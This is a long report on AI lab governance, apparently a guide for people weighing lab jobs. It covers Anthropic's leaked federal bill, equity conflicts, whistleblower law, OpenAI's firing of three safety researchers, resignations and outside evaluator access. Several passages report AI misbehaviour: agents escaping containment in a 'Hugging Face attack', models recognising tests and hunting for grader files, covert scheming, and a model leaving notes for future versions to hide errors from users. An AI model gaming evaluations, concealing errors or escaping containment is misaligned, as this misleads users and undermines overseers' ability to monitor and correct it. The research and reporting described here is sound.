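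In return for this federal system, states would lose their rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those rules make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. States would keep laws on child safety and civil rights, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

It is less clear whether states would also lose the power to halt a dangerous model. The draft mentions state laws and court orders that suspend a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and Calvin and Hashim think the passage is meant to block them. Wiblin points out that the passage isn't connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so states would keep this power as the text stands. He still can't see why anyone would include the passage except to take the power away, and that seems the most likely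 explanation.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is the usual comparison. The table also includes Anthropic's June framework.

| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates labs | Outsiders, with licensing and random assignment as options | Licensed outsiders | Registered outsiders who certify themselves |
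| How the government stops a model | Several options, including temporary orders in an emergency | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary | A court order that Commerce must win |
| Who can update the rules | An agency, within limits | Commerce, with broad powers | Congress, for most purposes |
| What happens to state law | Congress overrides it only in return for a very strong federal system | Congress overrides state frontier-AI laws | Congress overrides state frontier-AI laws, perhaps including orders to halt a model |

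The draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim likes its provisions on security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks it gives evaluators better access to information. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other labs had done, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. But he warned that if nobody licensed evaluators, labs would shop for the cheapest and least demanding ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that developers could write and loosen their own safety standards, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026).

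Anthropic's earlier statements make the draft harder to defend. In June the company wrote that Congress should not override state law unless federal rules at least matched the strongest measures in its framework, and the draft's rules don't. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wanted regulators to be able to update rules as the technology changed, but the draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for safe models. In 2024 it told Newsom that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. More than two years have passed, and Anthropic itself says AI has become much more dangerous.

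### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics on 18 October, in a reply thezvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that legislators had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, and that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic hoped would become law. He promised to rewrite the section on state law to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. This is a real concession, but the change wouldn't clearly let a state order a shutdown.

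He defended the court procedure by comparing it to the way governments handle urgent risks from chemicals or unsafe workplaces. thezvi replied that those dangers are ordinary by comparison, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even under the workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. thezvi wants the government to stop the model first and let the company challenge the order afterwards.

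thezvi also complained that an incident like the Hugging Face attack wouldn't meet the draft's damage threshold, although any reasonable person would want labs to report it. Here Cimino has the better of the argument. He says the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems, which is what OpenAI's agents did. But a duty to report such an attack wouldn't let the government stop the next one, and the high threshold for blocking a model remains.

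Several critics think Anthropic wants judges involved because of how the Trump administration has treated it. The administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock concedes that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit powers that a hostile president could easily abuse. Wiblin also finds this understandable.

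Fear of the president explains why the draft uses a court much better than it explains how the draft treats the states. If Anthropic distrusts the federal government, it could let California keep regulating labs. Wiblin suggests a small change to the draft that would let state attorneys general bring a case to the same court when the Commerce Secretary won't. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Anthropic was itself lobbying against a federal bill to stop states from regulating AI, which annoyed White House officials.

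Cimino's answer is that some members of Congress won't vote for a safety bill unless it limits regulation somewhere, so Anthropic has to offer them something. Obernolte and Trahan made a similar trade, though their June draft would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Cimino's argument looks weaker since the midterms because Democrats, who have mostly resisted overriding state laws, take over Congress in January. A weak federal law with no expiry date might now be worse than waiting.

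Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but according to Wiblin he treated it as a communication problem. In November he proposed five elements for legislation that go well beyond the October draft. If Anthropic's lobbyists now argue for these elements with equal energy, the draft will look like a bad mistake that criticism corrected. Otherwise, the draft will be a better guide than the November proposal to what the company wants.

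### Mandatory rules and voluntary promises

OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, Reuters reported. This fits its 2024 argument that the federal government should regulate AI, and the company had obvious reasons to look responsible after the Hugging Face attack. To judge the call, one would want to know which powers OpenAI would accept in a particular bill, and whether it would stop objecting to state laws while Congress decides.

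Twenty days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

OpenAI can ask for a law and sign a voluntary agreement while it waits without contradicting itself. The danger is that Congress takes the agreement as a reason not to legislate. The agreement may still help internal governance staff, who can point to their chief executive's signature when they ask for better controls. But the company designs those controls itself and can abandon them later, and its public policy staff may have to tell legislators that the agreement is working.

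### What can a policy employee change?

Policy staff have the most influence over details. They can explain to a legislator why a rule about public releases would miss a model used only inside a lab. Anthropic's draft would let a court halt internal use, which even thezvi considers a big improvement on earlier rules. Policy staff can also talk their employer out of a bad amendment or persuade it to support a good state bill. After the October criticism, Anthropic's policy team began rewriting its proposal within days.

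Governance and policy staff have much less say over whether the company keeps building stronger models, how much risk it accepts, or whether it wants governments to be able to stop it. Senior executives signed the main letters on SB 1047: Amodei for Anthropic, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, for OpenAI. Once executives choose a position, staff have to argue for it in meetings with people who assume the staff believe it.

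Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI for six years, most recently as senior adviser for AGI Readiness, a team the company disbanded when he left in October 2024. In a post about his departure, he wrote that it was hard to be impartial about a company while working closely with its people every day. He thought outsiders were right to question industry's policy ideas because of its financial interests, and he suspected that some bias had affected his own work.

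He had also found it too hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become too much for him. Even so, he felt he had done much of what he set out to do there. His account suggests that a policy job at a lab can be useful for some years and then become less so, as the company grows more prominent and more people review what its staff write.

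Brundage later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. When Anthropic's draft leaked, his colleague Nat Purser publicly argued that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change with the technology. A policy employee at Anthropic might well have agreed but could hardly have told a journalist so.

### Signs that a governance job has substance

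For an internal job, the reporting line matters a great deal. A reviewer who reports only to the executive responsible for launching the model will find it hard to recommend a delay. She is in a much better position if she can go to the board's safety committee without that executive's permission, and if the committee has met her predecessor. She also needs to see the original test results and records of internal use, since colleagues who want a release may leave awkward findings out of a summary.

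Governance and policy staff will inevitably disagree with management at times, and how a lab handles those disagreements is a good test of whose interests the jobs serve. In its June framework, Anthropic wants outside evaluators to be free to publish their disagreements with a lab's risk report. A lab could give its own reviewers a similar right, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous information. If it won't go that far, it could attach their written dissent to the report that goes to the board and the outside auditor.

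An applicant for a public policy job can ask to see the company's written positions and ask who can change them. A published position gives an employee something to cite when an executive wants to support a weaker bill. Letting safety researchers see draft bills before lobbyists circulate them also helps. Wiblin criticized Anthropic's draft partly because the company promoted it privately, which made it hard for employees or outsiders to object.

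The company should also be able to name a bill that it supported on its policy staff's advice and that would have cost it money or given a regulator real power over it. An applicant can ask whether she may refuse to lobby for a bill she thinks is harmful, and whether anyone has refused and kept their job.

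## Can lab employees speak freely, and what do their warnings and resignations change?

A safety researcher who loses an argument inside a lab can go to the board, tell a regulator, speak publicly or resign. Some people think being able to raise the alarm from inside is itself a good reason to take a lab job. But a warning only helps if she can bear the consequences of speaking and somebody acts on what she says.

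### Contracts and shares

Labs require staff to keep secrets, often for good reason. Details of a new model's design would help rivals, and a way past its safeguards would help criminals. But the same rules can also cover an embarrassing test result, and employees who aren't sure what they may say usually stay quiet.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and forbade them to mention the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox exposed the terms, Sam Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024, one of its co-founders said that people who had signed them could raise safety concerns.

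Equity can keep people quiet even without such clauses. Employees usually earn it, or "vest" it, over several years. Suppose a lab grants a researcher $4 million in shares, and a quarter of them vest each year. If she resigns after a year, she keeps $1 million and gives up $3 million. New staff often have to wait before anything vests. At Anthropic the wait is six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company, although he still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

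Vested shares still matter if an employee hasn't sold them. Since Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, even a tiny stake can be worth millions. If she has $10 million in shares and recommends delaying a model, and the delay cuts the share price by 10%, she would lose $1 million.

The listing also lets her escape this conflict by selling her shares. Previously she could sell only when Anthropic arranged a sale, but now she can sell on the open market once any temporary ban on staff sales ends, commonly after about six months. However, the law forbids her to trade on important information that investors don't have, such as an alarming test result she has just seen as a safety researcher. Unless she scheduled her sales in advance, she may have to hold her shares just when they are most likely to affect her judgement.

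### Should safety staff refuse equity?

Joe Carlsmith decided to accept equity when he joined Anthropic, and some readers of his announcement objected. One argued that a person who evaluates an AI system's character should make sure he won't lose a fortune by concluding that it is unsafe. The reader wanted such people to avoid all AI stocks, but thought equity in their own employer was much worse because their decisions affect its price.

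An Anthropic employee replied that he held equity and didn't think it affected his decisions much. He couldn't remember thinking about its value when he argued for things that would cost the company money. Another reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted this, but thought his friends, his secure, high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge biased him far more than the equity did.

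He had also made a legally binding pledge to give half of his equity to charity. According to another participant, Anthropic matches donations three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half of their equity, and one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter. Such a pledge reduces an employee's personal stake, but it may not reduce his interest in a high share price. If he hopes to fund work that could save many lives, he may care more about the price than someone who would spend the money on himself.

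Carlsmith agreed that refusing equity would remove much of the conflict, but noted that people can also fear losing a salary. He gave weight to his ability to donate, his own security and his freedom to change careers. He was also unsure what general rule would be best. Labs could pay safety staff the same total in cash, but if safety staff gave up equity without extra cash, some good researchers might choose better-paid capabilities work instead. He left open the possibility of giving up the equity later.

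Readers also disagreed about whether equity makes an employee more believable. Inside a company, an employee with equity can tell colleagues that a delay will cost him money too. Outsiders often suspect that talk of extinction is good for business, so they are more likely to believe someone with nothing to gain. For people who decide whether a model is safe, the best arrangement seems to be an equal amount of cash instead of equity. They could still lose their salary, but it wouldn't fall each time they recommended a delay.

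Carlsmith negotiated his terms on public writing before he started. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also tells the communications staff what he plans to write about AI. These are good terms, but he had a reputation and a good job to go back to, and a new graduate would have neither. He still expected some informal pressure, and said that losing the freedom to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

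### Do employees start to think like their colleagues?

People tend to move towards views that their colleagues share. Carlsmith had published his main views on AI before he joined Anthropic, so he and others can check whether those views change. He also planned to keep talking to people who disagree with the company. But he didn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' views, since they might be right about some things.

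Samuel Marks, who leads oversight research at Anthropic, suggests that lab employees don't usually stop believing AI is dangerous. Writing in a personal capacity in September 2026, he said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Employees' views on what the danger justifies seem to change more often. Coxon told Axios that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing on. A new employee could therefore become both more worried about AI and more willing to help build it.

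### What protects an employee who speaks?

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies to allow open criticism, and not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

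California's SB 53 law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

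These protections have large gaps. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, may not count as someone who manages safety risks, although other California laws protect any employee who reports a crime. SB 53 doesn't protect someone who tells a journalist or an outside safety group. Many worrying things at a lab are legal, and an employee who thinks the whole company is moving too fast may have no specific danger to report.

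The EU's AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the Act. The directive also protects people who go public, for instance if they first told the authorities and nobody took suitable action, or if the danger to the public is imminent. But the UK is outside the EU, so the directive does little to protect staff at DeepMind's London headquarters.

In its 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report violations of the framework and ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI has published a policy on raising concerns and runs a hotline. Such channels help when executives don't know about a problem, but they help less when executives know about it and have decided to go ahead.

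New York's city council is considering a stronger incentive, a bill that would give whistleblowers part of any fine the city recovers from an AI company (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*). The payment could partly make up for lost equity, but only if the company had broken a rule.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

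At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The dispute was about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text, called a chain of thought, to catch a model planning something harmful. OpenAI's researchers used it to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In summer 2026, staff at several labs discussed new designs that would let models reason longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni shared it inside OpenAI and by August had written a similar proposal with colleagues.

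On 1 September, The Information reported that a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

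OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They also said OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

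The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but he said "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

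Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem, so it is unclear what was.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. In OpenAI's favour, the researchers had publicly criticised the company before without losing their jobs. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and glad that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to publish details. But the researchers say it never explained in writing, even to them, what they had mishandled, and that makes its account hard to accept on trust. OpenAI also fired two researchers in 2024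 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

Whatever the truth, the firings probably made other staff more cautious. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. The three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees asking for clear rules on working with such groups. They also asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable and to honour its promise to bring in outside auditors. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

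SB 53 may not help them much. They might have a claim if they lost their jobs for warning a manager about a specific catastrophic danger. But the law doesn't protect discussions with an outside researcher like Greenblatt. These discussions are sometimes necessary, because one company can't set an industry-wide rule about readable reasoning. Model designs are also among the labs' most valuable secrets. Even Anthropic, which gave METR employee-like access, told its staff not to share model architectures.

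On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, so it did not use the firings as an excuse to abandon auditors. But thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* complains that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but an employee still can't count on an assessor to make her warning public.

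### What did the people who resigned say?

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*. In his letter, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in the company and in society. He also wrote that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. Anthropic had not answered Gizmodo's request for comment when Gizmodo published its story.

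Anthropic's weaker safety framework took effect two weeks later. The published extracts from Sharma's letter don't link the two events, since they don't mention the framework or any other decision. Outsiders can learn very little about Anthropic from a sentence that applies equally to the company, to Sharma and to all of society.

Coxon was much blunter. He had worked on capabilities himself, spending three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 8 September he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood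 the risks but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would be as responsible.

He didn't accuse Anthropic of a particular violation. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast competitors, but expected that pressure to race would make people cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called both companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure, but not fake. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he had told his managers about his concerns and considered moving to a safety job, but even this "felt like being complicit in the race".

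An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had always been open about the risks and had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Anthropic also cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The policy was a weak answer to someone worried about racing, because Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause seven months earlier.

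Two of Anthropic's safety leaders publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He also stressed that current models pose relatively little risk. Marks wrote that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't reliably align them. He said the plan, so far as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to train their successors better than people can train today's systems.

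Both men stayed at Anthropic, and Marks said he works there because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. Their posts are good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' fears accurately, especially as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. They also show that Anthropic's senior staff could say such things and keep their jobs. The posts are weaker evidence that the fears are correct, because nobody can yet measure the probability of extinction, and people at the same company may have influenced one another.

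David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years there, overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing models and then finding and fixing their problems. This approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as models become more capable, he wrote in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning.

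Robinson said his team was so busy with current models that it had little time for anything larger, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. He left, concluding that some of the pressure for these changes had to come from outside. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving security, monitoring and its work with outside evaluators.

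Robinson's warning is the most useful of the three for someone considering a safety job at OpenAI, because he held such a job for years and explained how the pace of releases limited what he could do. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, days before Robinson's essay, supports Pusateri's reply. But holding back one model doesn't show that the safety team has enough time to examine the next one.

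### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune reported more than 1,100 signatories, Nolan more than 1,300, and Wang, who also signed, 1,386. Wang guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier-lab employees.

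The letter is better evidence of what staff think than any one resignation, because the signatories still worked at the labs and far outnumbered safety researchers. However, signing carried little risk for them, particularly once their own bosses had signed. They also asked the government to act but did not promise to stop work themselves. The other 90% may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the letter.

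### Did the warnings change anything?

Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned, so Coxon may have had some influence on it. But METR's late-August report on the Hugging Face attack had alarmed Coxon shortly before he quit, and Amodei also cited the attack as a reason to slow down, so the attack may explain both the resignation and the essay. OpenAI and Anthropic's August pauses came before Coxon's post, so they weren't a response to it.

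Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, and politicians reacted quickly. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act urgently. Senator Ted Cruz said he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. But by late November, Congress had passed no major AI safety law.

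The clearest effect was in New York. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to testify on 5 October, and he told members that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Even there, the council was already considering new rules, so Coxon probably drew more attention to them but didn't prompt them.

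The warnings don't seem to have hurt the labs' business much. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Anthropic still sold its shares in November at a very high valuation. Investors may have thought the warnings were mistaken, or expected to make money before anything went wrong.

### Do labs fear losing their staff?

Some people think employees have more influence than these results suggest, because good researchers are scarce and losing many of them would badly damage a lab. In 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power they have when nearly all of them act together, but they used it to overrule the board and bring Altman back.

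A few safety researchers have much less leverage. OpenAI fired three well-known ones while the public was watching it closely, so it evidently thought it could manage without them. A threat from the people who train the largest models would be more serious. Coxon was one of those people, but he acted alone. If a hundred of them threatened to stop work unless their lab accepted a particular safeguard, executives would find it hard to refuse. That leverage may shrink as AI systems take over more of the research.

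Joe Rogero doubts that a job seeker should count on becoming a whistleblower. He argues that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because she is unlikely to keep her access afterwards. Junior staff don't see the most important decisions, and clear evidence of wrongdoing is rare. An employee might wait years for a document that proves executives ignored a warning, while her ordinary work helps the company grow.

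Coxon's case partly supports him. After four months at Anthropic, Coxon had no secret to reveal, and he can't go back to look for one. But he attracted more attention than most whistleblowers who have documents, and he kept using that attention after he left. People were interested because an insider seemed sincere and his colleagues confirmed what he said. However, Fortune counted his resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from a frontier lab since 2023, and the public may lose interest if similar warnings keep coming without new evidence.

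Staff who stay can speak more than once, as Hubinger and Marks can if Anthropic continues to allow it. They can also report a specific problem while there is still time to fix it. Rogero's argument applies most strongly to a junior engineer who takes a capabilities job mainly in the hope of exposing something one day, and less strongly to a safety researcher who would do useful work anyway and sees the test results herself.

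### Who resigns publicly?

People who resign publicly are an unrepresentative sample of lab employees. Someone who thinks her company handles risk well has little reason to write an essay about leaving, and few newspapers would print it if she did. Others leave quietly because they want another job in the industry. Someone who is very worried but has two years of shares left to vest may say nothing.

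Public resignations leave out contented employees, which makes staff look more alarmed than they are, but they also leave out some of the most worried employees. Coxon could give up his Anthropic equity partly because he had been there only four months and had equity elsewhere. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably vested their shares.

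Surveys avoid some of this. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of it. So people who quit weren't the only ones seriously worried about AI. But most of those researchers didn't work at frontier labs, and the survey is now four years old. An outside group could run an anonymous survey asking every employee of a lab whether they have seen managers overrule a safety concern and whether they would feel safe reporting one. None of the three labs seems to have published such a survey.

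## Can the same work be done outside the labs?

Someone who doesn't want a lab's shares, contracts or secrecy could do safety research at a university, a non-profit or a government institute. The main reason to join a lab anyway is access to its unreleased models, the weights of its released ones, its training data, its vast computing power, and its records of how its systems behave. According to this argument, some safety research needs at least one of these, so people can do it only inside a lab, or can do it much better there.

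The argument is right about some research, but it shows that a researcher needs access, not that the lab has to employ her. Until recently, access usually came with employment. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies, though on very different terms.

### Which research needs access?

Anyone can test a model for deception by giving it tasks through the public product and looking for lies, but models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Hobbhahn, who runs the deception-testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that such awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. When researchers suppressed it, covert misbehaviour became more common,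 so an ordinary test can make a model look safer than it is.

A researcher with more access can investigate why a model behaved as it did. The model's raw reasoning may show that it recognised the test. With the weights, she can search its internal computations for that recognition and try to switch it off. Training data can show whether the lab taught the model to pass. John Steidley of Palisade Research made this point about tests of whether models resist shutdown, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, show when a behaviour first appeared. To test a fix on a large model, she also needs enough computing power to retrain it.

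OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint project with Apollo, an outside research organisation, to reduce "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for its task. The two organisations trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and the models may have improved partly because they got better at recognising tests. Retraining o3 required OpenAI's help, but Apollo's researchers didn't have to join OpenAI to take part.

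Training records can also reveal what a test of the finished model misses. According to *Scheming research*, Apollo Research found no evidence in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. OpenAI later reported that the same model had begun, during training, to leave notes telling its future versions to hide errors from users. The two results don't contradict each other, since Apollo was making a comparison, but an evaluator would want to see notes like these.

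Some problems appear only when a lab's staff use a model themselves. OpenAI describes failures in an unreleased model that could work alone for long periods. Outsiders wouldn't have known there was anything to study, but OpenAI's staff turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole tasks before they restored limited access to the model.

Other important work needs none of this. Ren and colleagues used only public models to find that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked general ability. A Google employee might have found that paper harder to publish, since it criticises how Google DeepMind reports its results. Most research on law, forecasting and international agreements relies on public documents.

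### What can outsiders do with open models?

Open-weight models give outsiders some of the access that lab staff have. Anyone who downloads one can examine its internal computations, remove its safeguards, or train it to lie and then test whether a monitor detects the lie. The value of this work depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in 2024, about three months in late 2025 and about four months in 2026.

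The average may understate the gap at the very top. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model-comparison site Artificial Analysis showed a very large gap and that nobody had released an open model in the class of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so by that standard the lag was already about five months.

A lag of four or five months shouldn't matter much to someone developing a general method for finding deception inside a model, but it matters a lot to someone trying to warn people about a new hacking ability, because closed models will usually have it first. Researchers also can't learn from downloaded weights what data the developer used or how a closed model differs. The largest open models are expensive to run and even more expensive to retrain, so a university group may have to settle for a smaller one.

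### OpenAI's four agreements

Outsiders have often had access to closed models, but on terms set by the labs. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

That summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks to examine how it monitored its agents. They found several weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the two organisations couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

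After Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, OpenAI announced longer assessments by four organisations on 16 November. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and thezvi report these terms:

| | Task | What it may see | What it may publish | Payment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Relevant code, training data and records, checkpoints, selected staff | Two reports, with some evidence possibly removed | Paid | Four months |
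| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a study of monitoring is still under discussion | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Terms not clear from press reports | Unpaid, but may take computing or API credits | One training run at first |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results, safety documents, selected researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Unpaid, but may take computing or API credits | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 |
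| Goodfire | Study models' internal computations during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Paid | Not clear from press reports |

OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable. But it can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, and outsiders may struggle to tell when such a reason is an excuse. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also criticises OpenAI for often getting to approve the members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledges that METR's study is narrower than the one METR proposed.

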